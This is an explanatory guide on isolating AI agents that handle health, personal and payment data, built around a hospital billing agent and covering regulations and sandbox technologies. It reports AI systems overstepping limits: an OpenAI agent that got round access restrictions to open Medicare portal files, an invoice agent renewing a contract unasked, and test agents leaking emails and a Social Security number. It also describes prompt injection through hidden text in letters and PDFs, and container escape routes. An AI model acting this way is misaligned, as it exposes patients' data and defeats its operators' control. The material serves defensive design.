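# Sandboxing AI agents that handle health, personal or financial data: isolation boundaries and how to test them

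## Agent sandboxes and the data they must protect

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a shell, a database or a payment service. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the agent's code and tools run, to limit the damage that a mistake or attack inside it can do outside. Web browsers have long run code from unfamiliar websites similarly. But while a programmer writes a website's code beforehand, an agent chooses each step as it goes, and some organisations now let agents handle patient records, personal details and money.

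*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses tools. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model the instructions, the task and descriptions of the available tools as text. The model replies with text, which may contain a tool call (a structured request that gives a tool's name and the values to pass to it). If it does, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or after a maximum number of steps. Because the harness opens any database on the model's behalf, an engineer can put a check between the model's request and the harness's action.

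OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, explains that the harness coordinates the agent's work, while isolation depends on the environment where the work runs and the controls around it. A harness alone is therefore not a sandbox. An isolation boundary is a point where a technical control determines what may pass between the sandbox and anything else, such as a firewall rule that lets the sandbox connect to one database and drops all other traffic. Telling the agent never to email patient data does not create an isolation boundary, because only the model applies that instruction and, as Pirch and colleagues note, text that arrives later can override it.

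These boundaries protect several legal categories of data. Protected health information (PHI) is identifiable health data covered by the US law HIPAA, such as a ledger entry showing that a named patient had a knee scan on 3 March. Personally identifiable information (PII) is data that can be linked to a particular person, such as a home address or Social Security number. Payment data includes card numbers and bank account details. A diagnosis can't be replaced after a leak the way a card number can. One hospital bill can contain all three categories, and different rules apply to each.

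### One session of a billing agent

A hospital might use an agent to check insurers' payments against its bills. The agent would read patient accounts, run code to compare claims with payments, and propose refunds to patients who have overpaid.

A scheduler starts a session at two in the morning. The harness runs on a server the hospital controls, but the model runs on its provider's computers, so every record that enters the message list is also sent to that company. The agent first queries the hospital's database for the accounts on which insurers paid the day before. The query returns forty rows, each with a name, treatment date, procedure code and balance. The agent then opens the insurers' payment statements, which arrive as PDFs from outside the hospital, and a few letters that patients have uploaded to dispute their bills.

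The agent writes a short Python script to do the arithmetic. The harness sends the script and the forty rows to a sandbox on a commercial vendor's host, the computer and operating system on which sandboxes run. How firmly a sandbox separates code from its host depends on the type of sandbox. On one account, the hospital billed $1,240 for a knee scan. The insurer paid $1,120 and left the patient owing $120, but the patient had already paid $200 by card on the day of the scan. The agent calls the payment service to propose returning $80 to that card, and the proposal waits for a billing clerk. On another account, the insurer's figure makes no sense, so the agent sends the insurer a query with the claim number. The session then ends.

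This session crosses five boundaries.

| Boundary | What its control decides | Where the session meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Which files, processes and machines the agent's code can touch | The Python script should reach nothing else on the vendor's host |
| Network | Which outside destinations can receive traffic | The query should be able to go to the insurer and not to an unknown address |
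| Credentials | Which passwords and keys the agent can hold or use | The database and the payment service each require one |
| Data | Which records enter the session, leave it or remain afterwards | Forty accounts enter; copies may stay on the vendor's disk |
| Authority to pay | Which payments can go through, for how much and with whose approval | The $80 refund waits for the clerk |

The list overlaps with one in *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), which describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company and sorts the threats to them into six domains: exposed credentials, abuse of code execution, leaks through outgoing traffic, corrupted prompts, database access, and settings that drift apart between agents. Payments are not among the six domains, but they need their own boundary because a refund to the wrong card does harm even if no record leaves the hospital.

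### Where the danger comes from

The agent reads patients' letters and insurers' PDFs, which come from outside the hospital and could carry instructions meant for the agent. This is the most studied threat to agents, and its mechanism is explained more fully below.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker, by making a mistake or by pursuing its task recklessly. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it so that invoicing can continue. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

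On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation (Robinson, 2026, *OpenAI’s Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions*). It was looking for statistics on Australian health spending as part of an internal OpenAI evaluation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had met access restrictions and tried other routes, and that it "didn't accept no for an answer". It opened both public and non-public files (Robinson, 2026; Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, but the Australian investigation was still running in late September. OpenAI noticed the activity only in August and told the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, almost three months after the event. For a hospital,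 the delay may be the more worrying part, because a billing agent works at night with nobody watching it.

The other two sources of danger, other customers and whoever controls the host, come with renting computers. A sandbox vendor usually serves many customers, or tenants, who share its infrastructure. If the separation between them fails, another tenant's code could read the forty accounts even if the billing agent behaves perfectly. Whoever controls the host, including a dishonest employee or an intruder who has taken over the vendor's systems, can ordinarily read the memory and disks of everything that runs on it. Sandboxes do little to prevent this because they exist mainly to protect the host from the code inside them.

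Responsibility for these risks depends on who runs each part of the system. When a provider operates the whole agent platform, OpenAI assigns that provider much of the responsibility for infrastructure and for keeping tenants apart, while the customer still decides which data and how much authority to hand over. A hospital that runs everything except the model avoids some of these risks, but the model provider still processes whatever the harness sends it.

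### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that this happens because the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the model in one sequence, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts have authority over it. Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into saying something its maker forbids. A hospital might tolerate an embarrassing answer, but it cannot dismiss the risk of a dispute letter that contains, in type too faint for a clerk to notice, an instruction to send yesterday's accounts to a stranger.

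*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) classifies the attack through the letter as indirect injection, because the attacker supplies a document and never talks to the agent. In direct injection, the user is the attacker. The paper's real-world example is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft Copilot that came to light in mid-2025. A carefully worded email could make Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. According to Willison, vendors have fixed most flaws of this type quickly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. The models themselves remained vulnerable to injected instructions.

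*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder reported in August 2026 that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 working in a browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Gray Swan also runs a recurring public competition with scenarios similar to the billing agent's situation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists theft of private data and unintended financial transactions among the harms that its contestants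 try to cause.

A low attack success rate protects data less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If each hostile letter has a 0.5% chance of working, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 200 works is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. This figure is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and billing staff might notice the repeated letters.

Low attack success rates may also reflect weak testing. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, adjusting their attacks as they learned what worked. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were close to zero. The adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and human contestants beat all 12. Models have improved since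 then, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on the model's resistance alone to protect patient records.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

If some prompt injections will succeed, the harm they can do depends on the system's design. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Each is ordinary by itself, but when an agent has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that make it collect private data and send it out. Even a tool that loads images from the web can leak data, because the data can be included in the image's address.

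Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously; a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. Willison concedes that the trifecta covers only data theft, and welcomes Meta's version because it also covers other harmful actions. Including "change state" matters for payments because an attacker can cause a loss without stealing data, for example by forging a letter to win an $800 refund.

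The billing agent has all three properties, and the hospital could remove one in several ways. It could restrict outgoing messages to a fixed list of insurers and hold every refund for the clerk. Alternatively, it could split the work between two sessions. The first would read the letters and PDFs without access to any account and pass on only claim numbers and amounts. The second would start fresh and match those figures against the accounts, without receiving the original text. The split would make the system somewhat less useful, since a patient's explanation of a disputed charge would no longer reach the agent that handles the account.

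Meta acknowledges that people click through approval requests without reading them, and that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or privileges that are too broad. The rule would not have prevented the renewed subscription.

### Escape and misuse of permitted access

The sandbox failure most people think of is an escape, in which code inside reaches something that a control was supposed to block, such as the host's files or another tenant's memory. In misuse of permitted access, the agent causes harm with tools and permissions that its owner gave it, while every technical control works as configured.

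*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration of misuse. Its agents had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and a shell. Each ran on its own isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), away from anyone's personal files. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and asked an agent belonging to someone else for a table of all recent emails. The agent handed over 124 records with senders and subject lines, mostly unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the contents too, it returned the text of nine unrelated emails.

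In another test, the team planted personal details in an owner's mailbox. The agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number in one email. But when someone asked it to forward the whole email, it sent the number along with bank account and medical details. The refusal therefore depended on how someone phrased the request.

The data left through channels that the agents had for their daily work, so nobody had to break out of a virtual machine. Shapira and colleagues showed that such failures are possible but did not try to measure how often they occur, and their agents were early prototypes with no restrictions on tool use. Even one such failure might be serious in a hospital. Maiti argues that the same disclosure with patient records would be a reportable breach under HIPAA.

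This happened because the agent could read the entire mailbox and nothing outside the model checked whether the person asking was entitled to see the results. A stronger virtual machine would not have helped. OpenAI recommends enforcing permission at the affected resource. For the mailbox, the mail server, not the model, would check each request against the rights of the person behind it. For the billing agent, the patient database has to do the same check and refuse unauthorized requests even when they sound urgent and reasonable.

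## What health, payment-card and privacy rules require

The rules that protect the billing agent's data require organisations to restrict access to it, and some set a schedule for testing the restrictions. Several mention encryption, but none requires a particular kind of sandbox, such as a container or a virtual machine.

HIPAA applies to the hospital because it holds patient records, and the payment-card standard applies because it accepts card payments. The other rules below would matter if the hospital were in Europe, or if a financial company ran a similar agent.

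| Rule | Whom it binds | Separation | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule, in force | US healthcare organisations and their vendors | Access only for authorised people and software | Periodic evaluation, no set interval |
| HIPAA Security Rule, as proposed in 2025 | The same | Network segmentation | Vulnerability scans every six months, penetration tests every twelve |
| PCI DSS v4.0.1 | Businesses that handle card data, and their service providers | Optional, but it reduces what the standard covers | Segmentation tests every twelve months, or every six for service providers |
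| GDPR | Organisations in the EU, and some outside that serve people there | Measures appropriate to the risk | Regular, no set interval |
| GLBA Safeguards Rule | US financial companies other than banks | Access controls | Continuous monitoring, or yearly penetration tests and six-monthly vulnerability assessments |
| DORA | EU financial firms | Networks that the firm can cut off or segment at once | Yearly tests; for selected firms, a simulated attack every three years |

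### The HIPAA Security Rule in force

HIPAA's Security Rule covers electronic protected health information (PHI) and binds "covered entities" (health plans, most healthcare providers and the clearinghouses that process claims) and their "business associates", the vendors that handle PHI for them. The current text, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* in the eCFR, requires these organisations to limit access to "persons or software programs" that they have granted rights. An agent is a software program, so a hospital must decide what its billing agent may read, as it would for a new clerk. The hospital must also guard PHI against unauthorised access while it crosses a network, and record and examine activity in systems that use PHI. If the agent logged in with a clerk's account, the audit log could not show which of them had opened a record.

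The HIPAA Security Rule explicitly requires isolation only in special cases, such as a clearinghouse within a larger organisation. Otherwise, an organisation may use any measures that reasonably and appropriately meet the standards, given its size, its technical capabilities, the cost, and the likelihood and seriousness of the risks. A hospital could therefore justify either a container or a microVM if its risk analysis supported the choice.

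Some of the rule's detailed specifications are "required" and others "addressable". For an addressable specification, the organisation must assess whether the measure is reasonable for it and, if so, adopt it. If not, it must document why and adopt an equivalent where that is reasonable. Encryption is addressable, while removing PHI from storage media before anyone reuses them is required. The removal requirement matters for the forty accounts that may remain on the sandbox vendor's disk.

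The testing duty is looser. An organisation must evaluate its security periodically, by technical and nontechnical means, and again when changes in its environment or operations affect the security of PHI. Connecting an agent to the patient database is surely such a change. The rule sets no interval for the periodic evaluations and does not mention penetration tests, in which someone attacks a system with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.

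The regulator has been making this flexibility harder to rely on. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces HIPAA within the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), released a presentation on risk management in April 2026. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports OCR's position that organisations must identify, prioritise and address the risks to all the electronic PHI they handle. Certifications and third-party "HIPAA compliant" attestations do not satisfy this duty, according to Carrington Coleman's *Wade’s Health Law Highlights for June 2, 2026*, so a sandbox vendor's certification cannot replace the hospital's own analysis. Carrington Coleman's *HIPAA Update* (2026) summarises separate OCR guidance from early 2026 on systems for which no patch is available. OCR expects other controls on these systems, such as network segmentation (dividing a network so that systems in one part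 cannot freely reach those in another), so segmentation is already close to a legal duty there.

OCR addressed this guidance to every organisation under HIPAA and set no separate standard for those that use agents. It also takes enforcement action against software vendors. In March 2026 it announced a settlement with MMG Fusion, a software company that receives PHI from healthcare organisations. Physicians Practice's *HHS OCR’s continued enforcement under its Risk Analysis Initiative* (2026) reports that this was the twelfth settlement in an OCR campaign against inadequate risk analysis.

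### Minimum necessary data and the business associate agreement

HIPAA's Privacy Rule governs who may use and disclose PHI. Under its "minimum necessary" standard, an organisation must make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what a task needs. Disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment are exempt, but disclosures for billing are not. If the billing agent can match payments by claim number, the hospital would struggle to justify sending forty names to the model provider every night.

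HHS changed the Privacy Rule in November 2026 to support care coordination and strengthen patients' rights over their records (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). Before HHS released the change, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought it might exempt some disclosures involving health plans from the minimum necessary standard, for care coordination and case management. Such an exemption would be unlikely to help the billing agent, which compares payments and does not coordinate care.

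A business associate agreement (BAA) is the contract that HIPAA requires before a vendor may handle PHI for a healthcare organisation. The vendor must agree to comply with the Security Rule, report security incidents, including breaches, and obtain the same commitments from any subcontractor that handles the PHI. The hospital needs one BAA with the model provider, which receives the message list, and another with the sandbox vendor, which receives the script and the forty rows. If the sandbox vendor rents its hosts from a cloud company, it needs its own BAA with that company, but the hospital doesn't.

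Each company in this chain has promised to protect the data, but the hospital has a direct contract only with the first. The current Security Rule requires the hospital to get "satisfactory assurances" from a vendor in a written contract, but not to check the vendor's controls. A BAA may cover only some of a vendor's products, so the hospital has to confirm that it covers the sandbox.

### The proposed HIPAA rewrite

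HHS proposed much more specific duties in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). Organisations would have to segment the systems that handle PHI and test each year whether that segmentation and their other access controls work. A "qualified person" would have to carry out penetration tests. The proposal would also end the distinction between required and addressable measures and make encryption mandatory, with limited exceptions.

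The largest change for the billing agent would be a requirement that the hospital obtain written verification, at least once a year, that the sandbox vendor has put the required technical safeguards in place. Someone with security expertise would analyse the vendor's systems, and a person with authority to act for the vendor would certify the result. This would be better evidence than a signed BAA, although the proposed text would allow the expert to be one of the vendor's own employees.

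Even this version names no isolation technology. It requires segmentation "in a reasonable and appropriate manner", so the hospital must decide whether separate containers on one host are enough. The EHR Association, which represents makers of health record software, accepts in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that a technology-neutral rule stays enforceable as technology changes. But it objects that the proposal relies on unnamed "authoritative sources" for passwords and undefined "prevailing" standards for encryption, so organisations would have to guess what compliance means. It wants HHS to name published guidelines, as HHS already does in its guidance on breaches.

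None of these proposals is law, and HHS states that the current Security Rule remains in effect during the rulemaking. The government's September 2025 agenda projected final action in May 2026. The 2026 edition moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a "long-term action" (Higgins and Hafkey, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that only some of the proposals will survive, probably the less controversial ones. Alston & Bird also considers a final rule in some form likely (*HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027*, 2026).

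Some vendors' pages nevertheless present the proposal as settled. Kiteworks' *AI Agents, HIPAA, and the PHI Access Problem*, for example, promises to explain what the "2025 Security Rule amendments" add to the requirements for agents. The Privacy Rule changes of November 2026 may add to the confusion because they are final, while the Security Rule proposal is not. Under the proposed timetable, organisations would have 240 days from publication to comply, so a rule published in July 2027 would not bind the hospital until early 2028. Some existing BAAs could stay unchanged for several months after that.

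### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a contractual requirement, not a law, that card companies and banks impose on businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Its central concept is the cardholder data environment, meaning the systems that handle card data and those with unrestricted connections to them. A business doesn't have to separate this environment from the rest of its network, but if it doesn't, the standard applies to the whole network. This gives most businesses a strong financial reason to segment their networks.

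A business that relies on segmentation must penetration-test it every twelve months under Requirement 11.4.5 of PCI DSS 4.0.1. Requirement 11.4.6 shortens the interval to six months for service providers, which must also test after any change to their segmentation methods. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025), the test must cover every segmentation method in use and confirm that systems outside the cardholder data environment cannot get into it. The tester may be a qualified employee but must be organisationally independent.

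Appendix A1 of PCI DSS v4.0.1 adds duties for multi-tenant service providers, whose customers share servers or other resources and control their own portion. *To which types of service providers does PCI DSS Appendix A1* excludes companies that only rent out data-centre space and those that give each customer a dedicated server. A sandbox vendor whose customers run their own code on shared hosts seems to fit the definition if card data enters its service. Requirement A1.1.4 obliges multi-tenant providers to confirm by penetration test, at least every six months, that the separation between customers works. This requirement became mandatory after 31 March 2025 and is in addition to the tests under 11.4.6. The standard suggests setting up temporary environments that imitate two customers, then trying to reach one from the other and from the internet.

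A hospital would ask a sandbox vendor whether another tenant's code could read its patients' accounts, and of all these rules, A1.1.4 comes closest to addressing that question. Requirement 11.4.7 also obliges a multi-tenant provider either to give customers evidence, which it may redact, of penetration testing on the infrastructure they use, or to promptly let them run their own tests. But a vendor that forbids card data in its sandboxes may never have had to meet these requirements, and HIPAA has no equivalent for patient data.

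The hospital can keep most card data out of the agent's sandbox if the payment service stores the card number and the agent refers to the $200 payment by a transaction number. The hospital's assessor would still have to consider the harness, because it can send instructions to the payment service. A card number can also reach the agent if a patient writes it in a dispute letter that the agent reads.

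A segmentation test does not detect misuse of permitted access, such as the email disclosures in *Agents of Chaos*. The PCI council's *AI Principles*, published in September 2025, covers more of this problem and discusses agentic systems. The document is guidance, but AI systems must still meet every PCI requirement that applies to them. The council advises businesses to give an AI system its own limited credentials and keep other users' passwords away from it. It also advises them to log the system's actions, with its prompts and reasoning where possible, and to hold a named person responsible for those actions. When planning for attacks, it advises treating the system as a potential "malicious insider".

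The council also says that AI should not give management-level approval, though it may supply information for a decision and act once a person has approved. The billing agent's $80 refund follows this pattern if the clerk actually reviews it. The council recommends isolation but does not require it, and says a business could apply it at the level of physical machines, virtual machines, operating systems or containers.

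### European privacy law

If the hospital were in Lyon, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply to all the personal data in the session, including the names of patients' relatives in a dispute letter. Article 25 requires organisations to build data protection into a system's design and, by default, to process only the personal data necessary for each purpose. This limit resembles HIPAA's minimum necessary standard but has no general exemption for treatment.

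Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It lists encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes whose key the organisation keeps separately) as possible measures. It also calls for a process for regularly testing whether the measures work. An annual penetration test might satisfy this for a stable billing database, but it is harder to defend for an agent whose model or tools change every month.

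Article 28 governs vendors, which it calls processors. As under HIPAA, a hospital needs a contract with each one, and the same data-protection duties must bind any subcontractor. But the hospital has more control than under HIPAA. A processor needs the hospital's written authorisation before hiring a subcontractor. If that authorisation is general, the processor must announce changes so that the hospital can object. The contract must also let the hospital audit the processor. So a sandbox vendor could not move the forty accounts to a new cloud company without notice. It would also remain liable to the hospital for that company's failures.

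### Rules for financial companies

A lender that runs an agent on loan accounts may fall under the Safeguards Rule of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers many US financial companies that are not banks, such as mortgage brokers and payday lenders. A business that lends to patients might also qualify, but a hospital does not qualify merely by accepting cards. The rule requires companies to test their safeguards regularly. They must either monitor their information systems continuously or run penetration tests every year and vulnerability assessments every six months, with further assessments after material changes. Companies that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from this schedule. The rule also requires encryption and multi-factor authentication, though a company's designated security head may approve alternatives.

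The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, has the most demanding testing requirements. All but the smallest financial firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions every year. Firms selected by regulators must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, usually every three years. Testers study the attackers most likely to target the firm, then imitate their methods against its live systems. A firm may use its own staff as testers under certain conditions, but must hire outsiders for every third test.

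If a critical function depends on an outside technology provider, the firm must take steps to include that provider in the exercise. If including the provider could endanger its other customers, several financial firms can test it jointly. A bank that runs its payments agent in a rented sandbox might therefore have to test the whole arrangement by simulating an attack that starts with a forged invoice and ends with a transfer. The American hospital does not have to do this, even though its billing agent reads letters from strangers and can propose payments.

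## Separating agent code from the host computer

HIPAA and PCI DSS don't specify an isolation technology, so the hospital has to decide how strongly to isolate the billing agent's Python script from the vendor's host. Isolation designs differ mainly in how they handle the script's requests to the operating system.

A program cannot read a disk or open a network connection by itself. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the hardware and can reach everything on the machine. When the billing script opens the file that holds the forty accounts, the processor pauses the script and switches to the kernel. The kernel looks up the file, checks that the script may read it and returns a number that the script uses to refer to the file. Linux has more than 300 system calls, implemented in millions of lines of code.

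A sandbox has to withstand two kinds of attack. Suppose hidden text in an insurer's PDF has led the agent to write a hostile script. The script could try to read a file it should not have, such as another tenant's data, and would succeed if nobody had blocked access. It could also send the kernel a request that triggers a bug and gives the script the kernel's own privileges.

### Restricted processes

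The lightest design runs the script as an ordinary program and has the host's kernel block some of its requests. On Linux, seccomp filters system calls by type, and Landlock limits which files a program can open. When the script requests the accounts file, the request goes straight to the host's kernel, which opens the file because it is on an allowlist but would reject a request for another tenant's file.

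Some agents do this checking themselves, which is much weaker. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents, and all four enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who takes over that code may also get around the check. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes a tool called nono, which has the kernel apply the allowlist when the agent starts, so the model cannot override it. Its developers intended it for people working on their own machines, not for remote agents that run for long periods.

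This boundary holds only if the allowlist is correct and the parts of the host's kernel that the script can still reach have no exploitable flaws. A mistake in the allowlist exposes files that the script's user account can read, and a serious kernel flaw can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

### Containers

In a container, the script still sends its system calls to the host's kernel, but the kernel gives it a separate view of files, processes and network connections. When the script tries to open the accounts file, the kernel looks only in the container's file tree. Another tenant's file has no path there, so the script cannot open it. The container software Docker also blocks about 44 system calls by default.

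A container's boundary depends on the kernel that all the containers share and on the runtime, the program that sets up each container's private view of the system. Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. Dirty Pipe, a kernel flaw made public in March 2022, let programs overwrite files they were only permitted to read, and researchers used it to break out of a container. An attacker who escapes this way on a sandbox vendor's host could read every tenant's files and memory.

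*PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (raesene, 2022), a commentary on the PCI council's container guidance, concludes that Linux containers provide some isolation but perhaps not enough for higher-risk workloads. Ordinary Windows containers are worse, as Microsoft does not regard them as a security barrier, and the PCI guidance recommends running them with Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run its tools in Docker containers, but its documentation, quoted by Sophos, acknowledges that this is "not a perfect security boundary".

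### Settings that cancel a container's protection

An attacker can reach the host without a kernel flaw if the container's configuration provides a route to it. Most of the settings below come from Podala Narasimha's hardened configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines.

- Never use privileged mode, which gives a container nearly all the host's powers, including direct access to its devices.
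- Don't let the container share the host's view of processes or networks.
- Mount no host directories. In particular, keep out the socket that controls the container software, because a program that can use it can start a new container with no restrictions.
- Run the code as an ordinary user and prevent it from gaining privileges later. Drop all "capabilities", the separate powers into which Linux divides an administrator's authority.
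- Leave the default system-call filter on.
- Make the container's file system read-only, apart from a scratch directory, and fix the exact version of the software image it starts from.
- Switch off the Kubernetes access token, which otherwise appears inside the container automatically and may let the code give orders to the cluster.
- Limit processor time, memory and disk space, so that a runaway script cannot starve its neighbours.
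- Create a new container for each session, and patch the host's kernel and the container runtime promptly.

Kubernetes can enforce several of these rules. Its "restricted" security standard blocks containers configured to use privileged mode, the host's namespaces or a host directory. Defenders should still inspect the running containers. When Maiti audited a healthcare company's agents, the machines had different software versions and inconsistent security controls, so a correct configuration for one agent was poor evidence that the others were configured correctly.

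### gVisor's user-space kernel

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts another program between the container and the host's kernel. This program, the Sentry, reimplements much of Linux. It catches the script's request to open the accounts file, looks up the file in its own records and returns a number that it has issued itself. To obtain the contents, it may need the host's help, but the host's kernel accepts only a short list of system calls from it.

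An attacker must therefore usually find two flaws to take over the host. The first would have to be in the Sentry, which is written in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Exploiting that flaw would give the attacker control of the Sentry's process and this session's forty accounts. To attack other tenants, the attacker would still need a second flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can reach.

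An agent with administrator rights inside gVisor does not gain those rights on the host. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026), a demonstration on the gVisor project's own blog, runs an agent as administrator and runs Docker inside a sandbox with every capability switched on. The ban on host directories and control sockets still matters just as much, because gVisor cannot protect anything an operator deliberately passes into the sandbox.

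Some software also needs changes to run under gVisor. Perot and Chen had to assign fixed network addresses to one group of containers because the usual way of finding them by name did not work.

### MicroVMs

A microVM gives the script its own complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. The guest kernel handles the script's system call to open the accounts file, so the host's kernel never handles that call. If the guest kernel needs data from the disk, it requests a numbered block from a virtual disk. The processor then switches to the hypervisor, the software on the host that runs virtual machines. The hypervisor passes the request to a helper program, which reads the block from an ordinary file on the host.

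Firecracker runs virtual machines using KVM, the hypervisor inside the Linux kernel. Amazon built it for its service that runs customers' short programs. Kata Containers runs each pod (a container or group of containers that Kubernetes starts together) inside a small virtual machine, so engineers can keep their usual container tools. Kata can use Firecracker or another program, such as the older and much larger QEMU, to run these virtual machines.

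If the hostile script takes over the guest kernel, it controls a machine that contains only this session's data. To escape, it needs a flaw in KVM, in the processor's virtualisation features or in Firecracker, the helper program. Firecracker confines its own process, so a flaw there should not be enough to reach other tenants, but a flaw in KVM could expose the entire host. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) puts the program at about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU, which leaves less room for flaws in it.

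### Start-up time, memory and speed

The most detailed public measurements are several years old. Agache and colleagues measured Firecracker and QEMU in 2020, and *The True Cost of Containing* (Young et al., 2019) compared gVisor with ordinary containers.

| Design | Start-up | Extra memory | File and network speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Almost no delay | Almost none | Close to an ordinary program |
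| Container | Usually under a second | Little | Close to an ordinary program |
| gVisor | Slightly longer than a container | Memory for the Sentry | Opening and closing files up to 216 times slower, large downloads 2.8 times slower (2019) |
| Firecracker | Under 125 milliseconds (2020) | About 3 MB, plus the guest's own memory (2020) | About 13,000 small disk reads a second, on hardware capable of 340,000 (2020) |
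| Kata | Depends on the program it uses | About 131 MB with QEMU, plus the guest's own memory (2020) | Depends on the program it uses |

gVisor's developers have since reworked its file handling, so the figure of 216 probably overstates the cost today. Maiti gives much lower ones for gVisor in 2026: 20 to 40% for reading files sequentially, and 2 to 5 milliseconds to open a network connection. They come from a single company's deployment. The model took between 500 and 3,000 milliseconds to answer each time, so the company's agents were hardly slower. The billing script reads one small file and would hardly be slower either, but an agent that unpacks thousands of files might be.

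Start-up time matters more if every session gets a new sandbox. The Kubernetes Agent Sandbox project, which Podala Narasimha recommends, can keep a pool of sandboxes already running. This is safe as long as no sandbox returns to the pool after use, since a file left by one session could influence the next.

MicroVMs also need the processor's virtualisation features. A machine rented from a cloud company is often a virtual machine itself, and may lack these features or offer them only at reduced speed. gVisor can run without them, which makes it attractive to companies that don't control their hardware.

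### Advice on how much isolation to use

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the advice grades isolation on a scale from running an agent beside other workloads without separation to running it on dedicated hardware. Organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept. Because an agent might find a flaw in its sandbox, the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration.

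The NCSC also advises separating the agent's execution, the supporting infrastructure and the model where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The billing agent already has this separation, since its script, harness and model run on computers belonging to three different organisations.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends using a microVM, Kata or a full virtual machine to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's. Cloud companies have long relied on the same boundary. *Cloud security guidance*, an older UK government document, describes a hypervisor as the typical way to separate customers' computing and separate physical hardware as an occasional alternative.

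The usual argument for a hypervisor is that it exposes less code to attack than an operating system's kernel does. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, says this is why engineers generally consider containers weaker than virtual machines, and notes that designers can combine the two. Google Cloud calls the hypervisor a relatively strong boundary that code should not be able to cross easily. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also relies on this boundary when it measures how often agents escape from containers, running each container inside a hardened virtual machine.

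A hypervisor does not always expose less of the host. Hansen Partnership measured how much host kernel code several designs used while running the same tests. Nabla, which has no hypervisor, used less than the hypervisor-based containers. The method works less well for hypervisors because the tester must also trace their helper programs. A design that uses less kernel code can also still expose a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A vendor that advertises a hypervisor should be able to explain what its guests can reach on the host.

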